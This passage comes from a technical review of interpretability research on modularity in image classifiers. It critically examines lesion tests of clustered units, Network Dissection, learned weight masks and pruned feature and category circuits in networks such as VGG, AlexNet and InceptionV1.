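where x is the subcluster's measurement and μ is the mean for its random groups. If a lesion costs 6 points of accuracy and random lesions cost 4 on average, the result is 12/10 = 1.2. A value of 1 means that there is no difference, and the limits are 0 and 2.

Hod and colleagues used this formula instead of x/μ to avoid dividing by zero, but it lowers the average score when importance varies between subclusters. A subcluster that is twice as important as the random average scores 1.33, while one with no importance scores 0. Their scores average 0.67, although their average importance equals that of random groups. Even randomly chosen groups would tend to average slightly below 1, because their measurements vary. An effect measure a little below 1 is therefore poor evidence that a typical group is less important than a random one.

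### What the tests found

The table gives some of the results for groups based on weights across the whole network. Each cell contains the Fisher statistic, followed by the effect measure in brackets.

| Network and training images | Importance | Class range | Visualisation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, handwritten digits | 2.13 (1.123) | 0.91 (0.701) | 1.32 (1.003) |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 1.50 (0.682) | 2.12 (0.407) | 1.46 (0.871) |
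| VGG-16, ImageNet | 2.54 (1.205) | 0.49 (0.790) | 1.72 (1.043) |
| ResNet18, ImageNet | 1.42 (0.926) | 1.13 (0.957) | – |

VGG-16 provides the clearest evidence that some groups are unusually important, with a Fisher statistic of 2.54 (p ≈ 3 × 10⁻²³). If every subcluster had an effect measure of 1.205, the drop in accuracy from lesioning a subcluster would be about 50% larger than from lesioning a random group. The effect measure was also clearly above 1 for the other three ways of forming groups in this network.

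ResNet18's Fisher statistic of 1.42 is also significant (p = 3 × 10⁻⁴), but its effect measure of 0.926, with a standard error of 0.045, is within two standard errors of 1. Clustering ResNet18 produced more groups of high importance than chance would, but the groups weren't more important on average.

Across all networks and ways of forming groups, Hod and colleagues ran 80 tests, 20 for each measure. They corrected for the number of tests with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which aims to keep false positives to 5% of the positive results. In a list of 80 p values from smallest to largest, the 40th passes if it is no greater than 40/80 × 0.05 = 0.025. This was the cut-off in the study, and 40 tests passed:

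| Measure | Significant tests out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Importance | 19 |
| Visualisation score | 15 |
| Output entropy | 4 |
| Class range | 2 |

The procedure assumes that the tests are independent, but many of them used the same network with its units grouped differently, so together they provide fewer than 80 independent pieces of evidence.

Hod and colleagues concluded that the groups were coherent in the image features they responded to, but not in the classes they helped to recognise. Both significant results for class range came from the VGG networks trained on CIFAR-10, where the effect measures were only 0.407 and 0.692. Some groups in those networks had an unusually large class range, but most groups probably had a small one. In VGG-16, the Fisher statistic for class range was 0.49, well below chance. Lesions to its groups reduced overall accuracy more than random lesions did, but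 the damage was spread more evenly across the classes.

This difference between features and classes is consistent with Lange and colleagues' finding that grouping units by their inputs gives different groups from grouping them by their outputs. It would also make sense if many groups detect things like textures or edges that are useful for recognising many kinds of object. Class-related groups can form under other conditions. In *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules*, increasing the number of competing groups divides the classes more finely between them.

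The groups in VGG-16 were consistently but modestly more coherent than random groups. Their four effect measures for visualisation score ranged from 1.043 to 1.076, which correspond to responses about 9% to 16% stronger. The small convolutional network trained on handwritten digits showed no significant coherence on this measure.

Groups based on weights did about as well overall as groups based on activity, which surprised Hod and colleagues. The weight-based results are stronger evidence of coherence, because an activity graph already joins units that respond together, and we would expect a single image to be able to excite a whole group of such units.

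The results didn't depend much on the number of clusters. For the CIFAR-10 networks in the table, the Fisher statistic for importance was 1.50 with 16 clusters, 1.63 with 12 and 1.85 with 8.

### Strong units and weak units

A group can rank first in its comparison because its units are strong, even if they have nothing else in common. Suppose a layer has 16 strong units and 16 weak ones. Removing a strong unit lowers accuracy by one percentage point, removing a weak unit has no effect, and the losses add up. If clustering produces two groups of eight strong units and two groups of eight weak ones, removing either strong group lowers accuracy by 8 points, while removing either weak group has no effect.

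Removing a random group of eight units would reduce performance by 4 points on average, and only about one such group in 800 would contain only strong units. The two strong groups would therefore nearly always come first out of 20, and the two weak ones would come last. The Fisher statistic would be 1.86 and the effect measure 0.67, even though no group had its own sub-task.

The VGG networks trained on CIFAR-10 had a similar combination, with a Fisher statistic of 1.50 and an effect measure of 0.682. These numbers could arise in a network without separate sub-tasks, though they don't prove that clustering sorted the units by strength.

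The normalised cut accounts for each unit's total weight, so a general difference in strength shouldn't create groups on its own. However, a few very large weights can group strong units together, leaving the weak ones in the remaining groups. Weight size is less likely to explain the groups based on activity, because rank correlations don't depend on the size of a unit's responses. Those groups passed the importance test in all five networks that had one.

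Strength also has a harder time explaining the VGG-16 result, since the effect measures there were above 1. Sorting by strength could still produce this result if the strong groups were small and numerous, because every group counts equally in the effect measure, whatever its size. Comparing each group with random groups of the same total weight would test the explanation directly, but Hod and colleagues matched their random groups only on size and layer.

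Response strength also affects the visualisation score. Suppose two units each have a maximum response of 10, but the best image for the pair produces a response of 10 in one and 1 in the other. Their score is 11. Two weaker units that both reach their maximum of 4 on the same image score only 8, although they have more in common. Dividing each score by the sum of the units' separate maximum responses would give 11/20 = 0.55 for the first pair and 8/8 = 1 for the second, correctly ranking the second pair higher.

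Hod and colleagues lesioned units by setting their responses to zero, which could also exaggerate the importance of units that respond strongly. Suppose a unit's response is always between 4.9 and 5.1. It carries little information about the image, and the next layer can adjust to its usual value. Setting it to zero changes the next layer's input by about 5 for every image, which may do a lot of damage. Replacing the response with its average would remove the information without causing such a large shift.

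*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) discusses the same problem in language models. Setting responses to zero, or even to their average, can create combinations that never occur in normal use, so it is hard to tell whether the damage comes from a lost function or from the unusual input. The paper's main method avoids this by replacing each response with the unit's response to an alternative input. In one model, all three methods gave the same pattern of modules. That is reassuring about lesions in general, but the choice of method could matter more in VGG-16 than in a language model. A simple way to check would be to repeat the VGG-16 lesions with average responses.

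### Groups of near-copies

A group of near-copies of a single unit could pass the tests for both importance and coherence. If four units do the same thing, a network can lose one with little effect, but losing all four removes the function. A random group would usually contain only one or two of them. A single image would also activate all four. Lange and colleagues found that dropout produces such copies in small networks.

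Hod and colleagues accept that a group of copies would be a less interesting kind of specialisation, but they give two reasons to think that copies don't explain all their results. One is that groups based on activity, which should be more likely to put copies together, did no better overall than groups based on weights. This holds for most of their networks, but not for the VGG networks trained on CIFAR-10, which they trained with dropout. In those networks, the groups based on activity had Fisher statistics for visualisation score of 2.34 and 2.67, compared with 1.46 and 1.00 for the groups based on weights.

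Their other reason is that versions of these networks trained without dropout or weight decay still produced important and coherent groups. This comparison is hard to use because the lesion and visualisation tables contain identical figures for the new versions, apparently through a copying error. The figures probably belong in the visualisation table, since their standard errors are small, like those in the other visualisation results.

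If the effect measures of 1.032 and 1.049 for groups based on activity come from networks trained without dropout and weight decay, they support the explanation by copies more than Hod and colleagues suggest. The measures would have fallen from 1.327 and 1.379, so most of the extra coherence would have come from how the networks were trained, perhaps because dropout had produced copies. The Fisher statistics of 1.48 and 1.76 would still be well above chance, leaving some coherence unexplained.

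Near-duplicates are common in at least some other networks. *Task Relevance Is Not Local Replaceability* (2026) reports that 28–48% of units in layers near the input have a single near-duplicate in the same layer. The study also tested how well other units could stand in for a missing one, by replacing a unit's response with a linear prediction from eight related units in its layer.

A similar test could show whether the units in one of Hod and colleagues' groups are copies of each other. A researcher could keep one unit and replace the others with predictions based on it. If the network remained accurate, the units would be little more than copies. If accuracy fell as far as it did after a full lesion, the units would have to be doing different things.

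### From a promising group to a sub-task

Even an important and coherent group may not have a function that a person could describe. It might contain one essential unit and several that do nothing, or provide a signal that many unrelated computations depend on. Hod and colleagues acknowledge that they can't be sure their measurements are reliable proxies for sub-tasks that people can understand. Their method doesn't identify what a group does or how groups work together, so they present it as a way to choose groups for closer study.

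The small number of random groups makes it hard to tell which individual groups are important. A group that is no more important than random ones still has a 5% chance of coming first out of 20, so in a network with 200 such groups, about ten would come first. The Fisher statistic can show that a network has more first places than expected by chance, but not which groups came first because they were important.

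More random groups would help, because a comparison with only 19 can't give a p value below 0.05 for a single group. *Denoising Models Develop Human-Like Perceptual Illusion Representations Across Architectures* (2026) used 500 random groups for a single comparison in a network that removes noise from images. Switching off 140 units sensitive to a visual illusion reduced a measured difference in the network's responses by 43.8%. Switching off random groups of the same size reduced it by 4.7% on average, and the p value was 0.008.

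Testing one layer at a time also makes it hard to compare these groups with branches, which run through several layers. *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025), which studies networks that learn from rewards, points out that modules in layered networks extend continuously through neighbouring layers. The Louvain algorithm, a standard method for finding groups, tends to split these modules because it doesn't take into account that only neighbouring layers connect. Hod and colleagues used a different algorithm, but they divided each cluster by layer before testing it. Lesioning all of a cluster's units at once would be closer to switching off one of AlexNet's branches.

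Casper and colleagues, from the same Berkeley group, later combined the tests with measures of clusterability and concluded that image classifiers are often locally specialised. Filan, also from the group, used importance and coherence in his thesis. Outside the group, *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks* cites Hod and colleagues as an example of clustering units by the correlations between their responses. None of this work shows whether strength or copying explains the original results.

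A more basic limitation is that the method can find only groups of whole units. Saha and colleagues looked for a division in networks trained on images between content (the objects and layout of a scene) and style (its textures, colours and artistic rendering). In their test set, each image had 99 others with the same content in different styles, and 99 with the same style but different content.

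They divided each network's responses into a content part, a style part and a remainder. In one version, each part was a set of whole units. In the others, a part could consist of combinations of units, which either had to be perpendicular to one another or could be at any angle. They trained each division to place images with the same content close together in the content part and images with the same style close together in the style part.

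They then found each image's 99 nearest neighbours in each part. The style ratio is the number of neighbours with the same style in the style part, divided by the number with the same style in the content part. The content ratio is the equivalent for content. These are the results for Swin-Base, an image classifier that is not a convolutional network:

| Parts made of | Style ratio | Content ratio |
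|---|---|---|
| Whole units | 1.10 | 1.02 |
| Perpendicular combinations | 7.23 | 2.56 |
| Combinations at any angle | 16.08 | 5.26 |

With whole units, the two parts were almost interchangeable. With combinations of units at any angle, the style part retrieved 16 times as many images in the same style as the content part did. Saha and colleagues found the same order in other networks, including the convolutional VGG and ConvNeXt families. ResNets were the main exception, because none of the divisions retrieved images in the same style very well.

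The method of Hod and colleagues would miss a division like this. But Saha and colleagues trained their divisions to separate two functions they had named in advance, which is easier when the combinations are more flexible. They report evidence from control experiments that the divisions are not artificial. For image networks, they measured only what information each part contained. They didn't test whether a network without its content part could still judge texture but no longer recognise objects, though they describe this test as a natural next step.

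## Searching for the units and weights behind a given function

Hod and colleagues started with groups of units and tested whether the groups had functions. Researchers can also start with a function, such as recognising terriers, and search for the part of the network that carries it out. That part may be a single unit, a set of weights, or a path from the image to a unit.

A search like this nearly always returns something, but it is hard to tell whether the result is a module the network relies on or a part that is merely sufficient by itself. Suppose a unit responds when its input exceeds 4, and two identical groups of earlier units each supply 5 whenever a dog appears. Either group is sufficient, so a search for a small dog-detecting sub-network will return one of them. But if that group is switched off, the unit still responds because the other group supplies 5. Keeping only the chosen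 part therefore tests whether it is sufficient, while testing whether it is necessary requires removing it from the intact network.

Both tests, like Hod and colleagues' lesions, depend on what replaces the missing parts. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) notes that researchers often fix everything outside a circuit at constant values, such as zero or the average response. A circuit that works with one replacement may fail with another.

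### Matching units to concepts

In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) automated the labelling of single units. They combined several image collections in which people had labelled objects, parts, materials, textures and scenes, mostly pixel by pixel. They also gave every pixel one of 11 colour names.

For each unit, they found the level that its response exceeded at only 0.5% of positions across all the images. They then enlarged the unit's map to the size of the image and marked the pixels above that level as its active region. The overlap score for a unit and a concept is

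overlap = pixels in both the active region and the concept / pixels in either

with both counts added up over the images that have labels of the relevant type. If the active region covers 500 pixels, "dog" covers 1,500 and they share 300, the score is 300/1,700, or about 0.18. Bau and colleagues called a unit a detector if its best score was above 0.04, and rated a layer by how many different concepts had a detector.

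That threshold is easy to pass for some concepts. In the example, the unit would count as a dog detector even if only 77 of its 500 active pixels were on dogs. Bau and colleagues report that other thresholds change the number of detectors but not the ranking of networks.

But the threshold can be impossible to reach for common concepts. The active region covers about 0.5% of all pixels, so if a colour covers 12.5% of them, even a unit that responds only to that colour can't score above 0.5/12.5 = 0.04. The 11 colours cover about 9% of pixels each on average, which limits a typical colour unit to about 0.055. The method is therefore a poor way to count colour units on AlexNet's two cards.

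In AlexNets trained on ImageNet and on scene photographs, units in the first two layers mainly detected colours and textures, and more object and part detectors appeared in the fifth. Bau and colleagues asked people to judge the automatic labels for the scene network, using only units that people could interpret consistently. In the first layer, the judges accepted 37% of the automatic labels and 82% of labels written by other people. In the fifth, they accepted 71% and 91%. Bau and colleagues attribute the low first-layer figure for automatic labels to the limited choice of simple colour and texture concepts.

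Network Dissection leaves the network unchanged, so it can't create a sub-network that wasn't already there. It can still mislead, because a unit's activation may overlap with the dogs in images without affecting the network's answer. Lesioning the unit would test whether it has an effect. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020) comes closer to this test by examining how object-specific units in a scene-generating network affect the objects it draws.

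### Rotating the unit axes

Labelling individual units makes sense only if they are easier to interpret than random combinations of units. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) had claimed that they were not. To test this claim, Bau and colleagues treated the responses of a layer's 256 units as coordinates in a 256-dimensional space and rotated the axes at random.

With two units, a rotation is easy to follow. If one unit's response to dogs is d and the other's response to cars is c, a rotation by 45° replaces them with

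(d + c)/√2 and (d − c)/√2

The first mixture responds to dogs and cars alike, and the second is positive for dogs and negative for cars. The rotation loses no information, because the next layer can recover d and c by adding and subtracting. A network with a rotated layer and a matching correction produces exactly the same outputs as the original.

Rotating the space in the fifth layer of the AlexNet trained on scenes reduced the number of concepts with a detector by 80%. Partial rotations reduced the number by less. If most directions in the space were interpretable, a rotation would change which concepts had detectors but not how many did. A longer paper, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), also concludes that units are significantly more interpretable than expected.

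This result supports describing a branch by listing what its units detect. It is compatible with Saha and colleagues' finding that combinations of units separate content from style better than whole units do, because they searched for useful combinations, while Bau and colleagues chose theirs at random.

When Bau and colleagues widened the fifth layer from 256 to 768 units, the layer had detectors for more concepts, but widening it to 1,024 or 2,048 units added few more. A shortage of units may therefore limit, up to a point, which features a layer represents separately. Training from different random starts produced similar numbers of detectors.

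### Learning a mask over frozen weights

Two functions can share a unit but use different weights to reach it, so a search among units may miss the division. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, searched among individual weights instead. They trained a network on a complete task, froze its weights and chose a sub-task. They then gave each weight a number l, which sets the probability of keeping that weight:

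probability of keeping = 1/(1 + e^(−l))

Every weight starts with a probability of 0.9. At each step, the training program draws a random on-or-off mask using these probabilities, runs the network with the remaining weights, and adjusts the values of l to reduce

error on the sub-task + α × (sum of all l)

The second term pushes l down for any weight that the sub-task doesn't need. At the end, the mask keeps the weights whose probability is above 0.5. Csordás and colleagues allowed only on and off because fractional mask values could rescale the weights and so change what the network computes.

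If the constant α is too small, unnecessary weights stay in the masks and the sub-tasks seem to share more weights than they do. If it is too large, the masks lose weights that the sub-tasks need. Csordás and colleagues chose α by raising it for a mask trained on the complete task until accuracy began to fall, then lowering it slightly.

One test for specialisation used a fully connected network trained to add or multiply two numbers modulo 100, with the same input and output units for both operations. With only the weights in the addition mask, the network added perfectly but never multiplied correctly, and it usually added when asked to multiply.

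That result is weaker than it looks, because the addition mask was trained only to preserve addition. Removing the addition weights is more informative. Accuracy fell to 13% on addition and 69% on multiplication, so the removal hurt addition more but also affected multiplication. Removing the multiplication weights reduced accuracy on both operations to 20% or below. Multiplication used 3.8 times as many weights as addition, and evidently many of them mattered for both.

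To test for reuse, Csordás and colleagues trained a network to calculate a + b and c + d, with separate input and output units for each sum. They gave the network one pair of numbers at a time, so it could have used the same hidden weights for both. The table shows its accuracy with different weights kept. Guessing would be right 1% of the time.

| Weights kept | a + b | c + d |
|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 100% |
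| Mask for a + b | 100% | 1% |
| All except the mask for a + b | 20% | 94% |
| Mask for c + d | 1% | 100% |
| All except the mask for c + d | 92% | 21% |

The network had learned addition twice, once for each pair of numbers. To check that the method could detect sharing, Csordás and colleagues copied one pair's input and output weights to the other, so that the hidden layers could not distinguish the two pairs. The two masks then overlapped almost completely in the hidden layers. They concluded that ordinary networks specialise but don't reuse weights, and that whether two functions share weights depends more on whether they share inputs and outputs than on how similar they are.

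### Can a mask create what it finds?

Choosing which weights to keep is a form of learning. Csordás and colleagues point to earlier work in which masks over random weights achieved non-trivial accuracy. Those masks can't have revealed functions learned in training, because the weights had never been trained.

To check their masks, Csordás and colleagues applied them to about half of a network's layers and left the other layers intact. If a mask had created a new computation, the masked layers would probably produce signals that the intact layers couldn't use. Accuracy fell only slightly in nearly every case. The exception was when they masked the early layers of a large network for the two sums.

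This is reassuring, but a more direct control would be to train masks for the same sub-task on an untrained copy of the network. If those masks were nearly as small and accurate, a mask on the trained network would provide little evidence about what the network had learned.

When a network contains duplicate sub-networks, a mask can select one that is sufficient for a function but not necessary. In the network for the two sums, Csordás and colleagues removed the hidden weights in one sum's mask but left the input and output layers complete. The network still got about 90% of answers right for both sums.

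When Csordás and colleagues also limited the input and output layers to the weights that the complete task seemed to need, accuracy on the damaged sum fell to around 7%. The backup apparently relied on input or output weights that the mask for the complete task had discarded. They don't know why the network behaved like this.

Repeating a search doesn't necessarily reveal backup sub-networks that could do the same job. In small convolutional networks, two masks trained separately on the same pair of image classes overlapped by 93% on average, so the method gives stable results. But two searches could find the same sub-network because it is the easiest to isolate, even if a backup exists. Removing the first sub-network and searching again would be a better test.

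### Weights for a single class

Csordás and colleagues also looked for weights that served one image class, using convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10. They trained one mask on all ten classes and ten more with a different class left out each time. A weight that appeared in the first mask but not in the mask trained without aeroplanes was a candidate aeroplane weight. They used the same output-layer mask throughout, so the masks could differ only in the earlier layers.

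In a small network trained with dropout, removing the weights for one class reduced accuracy on that class by 40–60% and had little effect on the other classes. The drop was smaller in the same network trained without dropout, and close to 100% in ResNet-110, a much deeper network. Without its aeroplane weights, the small network tended to misclassify aeroplanes as birds or ships, perhaps because all three often have blue backgrounds.

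By contrast, Hod and colleagues rarely found groups of units that mattered much more for some classes than others. The two results are compatible because Csordás and colleagues searched specifically for class differences and could assign different weights of a single unit to different classes.

The size of the drop is harder to interpret. Preserving the "aeroplane" answer doesn't help a mask trained without aeroplanes, and suppressing it may even improve accuracy by preventing the network from giving it by mistake. The mask could do this by removing a few weights that raise the aeroplane score, without removing the features that distinguish aeroplanes. Training a new output layer on the masked network would test this. If accuracy on aeroplanes recovered, the features would still be there.

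### Pruning the path to one unit

A mask can locate a sub-task such as addition, but it doesn't show how the network builds a particular feature. In *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs*, Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez (2022) chose a single unit and looked for a small set of kernels across all the layers leading to it that could reproduce its responses. They didn't retrain the weights they kept.

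Trying every set of kernels would take too long, so they gave each kernel a saliency score. Let a be the kernel's contribution at one position and f the response of the chosen unit. The score for one image is the average over positions of

|a × ∂f/∂a|

The gradient estimates how much f changes for each unit of change in a, so multiplying the gradient by a estimates how much f would change if a became zero. Hamblin and colleagues added up the scores over many images and kept the highest-scoring kernels.

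The estimate can fail when one kernel suppresses another. Suppose a ReLU unit on the path receives 2 from one kernel and −5 from a second. Its output is 0, and a small change in either contribution leaves it at 0, so both kernels score zero for that image. But removing the second kernel would raise the output to 2. Summing scores over many images helps only if the second kernel also contributes when the unit is active.

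Hamblin and colleagues extracted circuits for 60 units in each of several networks, including AlexNet, VGG11 and ResNet18. They used 2,000 ImageNet photographs to score the kernels, then correlated each circuit's responses to those photographs with the original unit's responses. Circuits based on gradients preserved the responses better than circuits made of the largest kernels. We would expect this if some large kernels serve other units instead.

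They then tested all 896 units in the last three convolutional layers of AlexNet. In a version fine-tuned to have fewer large kernels, every unit had a correlation above 0.99 when half the kernels remained. When 20% or fewer remained, the correlations varied widely between units. For one third-layer unit, 13 of the 12,864 relevant kernels were enough for a high correlation, and the resulting circuit seemed to detect a magenta dot to the right of centre.

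Such small circuits were unusual. When Hamblin and colleagues kept only 0.1% of the kernels in the fine-tuned network, about 81% of the circuits had no path left from the image to the unit. When they kept 1%, about 6% had no path left.

The correlation is also a lenient check, because it doesn't measure how strong the circuit's responses are. Testing each circuit on new photographs would be stricter. These tests show only whether a circuit is sufficient, so the complete network might still contain backups for the 13 kernels. Removing the kernels from that network would show whether it does.

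Hamblin and colleagues' experiment with polysemantic units has a better control. One unit responded strongly to both terriers' faces and metal cylinders with horizontal lines. The researchers extracted one circuit from the terrier images and another from the cylinder images. Each circuit preserved responses to its own category after losing many of its responses to the other. The two circuits shared most of their first-layer kernels but differed in later layers.

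A control experiment mixed the terrier and cylinder images and split them at random into two halves. The circuits for the two halves overlapped heavily, and each preserved the unit's responses to both terriers and cylinders. The earlier separation between circuits therefore came from the difference between terriers and cylinders, not from using two sets of images. This is good evidence that the unit combines two computations, although it doesn't show whether either has a backup elsewhere in the network.

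None of these circuits tests AlexNet's colour split. The original two-card network has 1,024 units in its last three convolutional layers, so Hamblin and colleagues used a different version. Applying their method to the original would be worthwhile, because a third-layer unit there can take input from both cards. A researcher could count how many kernels in the unit's circuit connect to each branch. If most circuits relied on a single branch, the colour split would extend beyond the point where the branches join.

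### A circuit for each category

Andrade and several co-authors extended this method to AlexNet's 1,000 output categories. They described the work in three conference abstracts that give few details, so the results are provisional.

In *Dissecting sparse circuits to high-level visual categories in deep neural networks*, Andrade, Alvarez and Konkle (2025) removed the connections that contributed least to each category's output unit, then measured the "circuit substitution accuracy" of what remained. The typical circuit reached 85% of the complete network's score with only 5.0% of the connections, and the typical score peaked at 188% of the complete network's with 13.3%. Andrade and colleagues suggest that the complete network uses inhibition to settle conflicts between competing pathways, and that pruning removes some of the interference.

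The scoring method could also explain the improvement. Andrade and Konkle (2025) describe it in more detail in *Isolating sparse, category-computing circuits in deep neural networks*. They replace one output unit's score with the score from its pruned circuit and leave the other 999 scores unchanged. The accuracy is the fraction of the category's images that the network then recognises, minus the fraction of other images that it assigns to the category.

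They used 20 images from each category to extract the circuits, or 20,000 in total. Suppose the complete network recognises 10 of the 20 terriers and wrongly calls 10 of the other 19,980 images terriers. If the second fraction is a share of those 19,980 images, the score is about 0.50. Now suppose a pruned circuit recognises 19 terriers but also gives 200 wrong "terrier" answers. Its score is

19/20 − 200/19,980 ≈ 0.94

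This is 188% of the original score, but only 19 of the 219 "terrier" answers are correct. Simply raising the terrier unit's output for every image could have this effect.

Andrade and Konkle refitted the bias of each pruned output unit to get the highest score, because pruning can shift the unit's responses up or down. Refitting the complete network's biases too would make the comparison fairer. If the complete network then did as well as the circuits, the circuits' gain would have come from refitting the biases.

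Andrade and Konkle's own circuits scored lower than the complete network on 30 new images per category, averaging 47.5% compared with 52.3%. Andrade and Konkle report an average "sparsity" of 45.3% but don't define the term. Hamblin and colleagues use it for the share of kernels kept. If Andrade and Konkle do too, these circuits kept a much larger share than the 5.0% in the other abstract.

Both 2025 abstracts report that the overlap between two categories' circuits ranges from below 1% to above 99%, depending on the pair. Andrade and Konkle add that most pairs were highly similar, which suggests extensive sharing rather than a separate module for every category.

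### Animate and inanimate routes

In *Excitation-inhibition balanced pruning yields sparse, accurate category computing circuits*, Andrade, Vaziri and Alvarez (2026) pruned positive and negative connections separately to keep excitation and inhibition balanced. They also changed how they divided the pruning between layers. The resulting circuits used 6% of the network and were 2% more accurate than the full network.

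The circuits kept about 93% of the weights in the first layer but only 5.2% in the sixth, which is the first fully connected layer. Two circuits that each keep 93% of a layer must share at least 86% of it, so the circuits for nearly every category included most of the first layer. If the first layer contains separate colour and edge filters, both kinds probably contribute to most categories.

In the sixth layer, the average circuit kept 5.2% of the connections, so the average connection appeared in 52 of the 1,000 circuits. The median connection appeared in only 3. The layer therefore has some connections that a great many categories use, and many more that hardly any use.

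Andrade and colleagues combined the circuits for animate categories into one set and those for inanimate categories into another. The two sets separated increasingly through the early convolutional layers, and in the later fully connected layers, many connections served one set almost exclusively. In the abstract, they call these "emergent animate-inanimate routes".

Some of this separation would occur by chance. A connection that appears in only one circuit always belongs to a single set. If half the categories were animate and a connection appeared in three circuits at random, all three would be in the same set a quarter of the time. Randomly assigning the labels "animate" and "inanimate" to the categories would show how much separation to expect by chance.

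Even a larger separation might not mean there are two routes. Many of ImageNet's animals are closely related breeds of dog, whose circuits could share connections that insects and fish don't use. If there is a general animate route, insect circuits should overlap more with dog circuits than with furniture circuits. Removing the connections shared by animate categories should then harm recognition of both insects and dogs but have little effect on furniture. The abstract doesn't report this experiment.

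*Mechanistic Evidence for Preserved-but-Misaligned Representations in Non-IID FedAvg* (2025) identifies class circuits by learning an on-or-off gate for each output channel of a frozen network. It tests whether a circuit is sufficient by measuring accuracy on the chosen class with only the circuit's channels active, and separately tests whether the circuit is necessary.

### Circuits from example images

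Rajaram, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic Discovery of Visual Circuits*, started with a few example images of a concept, so the concept did not need an output category or a known unit. For each pair of units in neighbouring layers, they multiplied the size of the first unit's response by the gradient of the second unit's response with respect to the first's, then averaged over the examples. They selected a fixed number of units in each layer and kept revising the selection until the units had the strongest possible links to those chosen in the neighbouring layers.

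Given 100 photographs of cars, the method recovered all four units of a car circuit that Olah and colleagues had found by hand in InceptionV1, along with other car-related units. In this circuit, a window unit, a wheel unit and a car-body unit feed a car detector in the next block.

The circuit also crosses InceptionV1's branches. Judging by the units' numbers and the branch sizes that Szegedy and colleagues list, two of the three earlier units are in the 3×3 branch and the other is in the pooling branch, while the car detector is in the 5×5 branch. This is possible because the branches join between blocks. A circuit can therefore have a clear function without belonging to any one branch, even in a network where some branches specialise.

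To test whether their circuits were necessary, Rajaram and colleagues fine-tuned InceptionV1 on composite images, each made from two ImageNet categories. For example, one class combined sports cars with loafers, and another combined pyjamas with loafers. They extracted a circuit for each category and cut the connections within it, leaving the rest of the network's responses unchanged.

Cutting the sports-car circuit left the network about equally likely to choose any class that included loafers, apparently because it could still recognise loafers but no longer sports cars. Across the ingredients, cutting these circuits reduced accuracy on the relevant classes much more than cutting the units with the strongest responses. Cutting units chosen at random or by the size of their weights had almost no effect. Accuracy on the other classes rose slightly.

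This is stronger evidence than a circuit's ability to work alone, because the damage was specific to one ingredient and the comparison groups rule out a general effect of lesions. But Rajaram and colleagues designed the classes to have separate ingredients, which may have led the network to represent them separately. Categories in ordinary photographs have no such known parts.

The method was also applied to CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Words written on an image can mislead CLIP. For example, it calls a red traffic light green if the image has "green traffic light" written on it. Cutting a circuit for text, which removed 6% of the connections in one layer, raised accuracy on such images from 3% to 87%. The circuit was therefore necessary for at least some of these errors.

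*Granular Concept Circuits* (Kwon, Lee and Choi, 2025) extracts several circuits from a single image. The method starts with every unit whose response to the image is among the top 1% of that unit's responses, and traces connections forward from each one, layer by layer. It connects two units in successive layers if switching off the earlier unit lowers the response of the later one by enough, and if both respond strongly to enough of the same images. In ResNet50, a photograph of a scoreboard produced 17 circuits, including ones for sky, flags and a clock.

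The second condition makes the circuits look coherent because it rejects connections between units that respond to different things. A circuit of similar units is therefore weak evidence that the network itself groups them. Kwon and colleagues also ignore connections where switching off the first unit raises the response of the second. The black-and-white detectors in InceptionV1's mixed3a rely mostly on inhibition from colour units, so this method would miss the main connections behind one of the clearest examples of branch specialisation.
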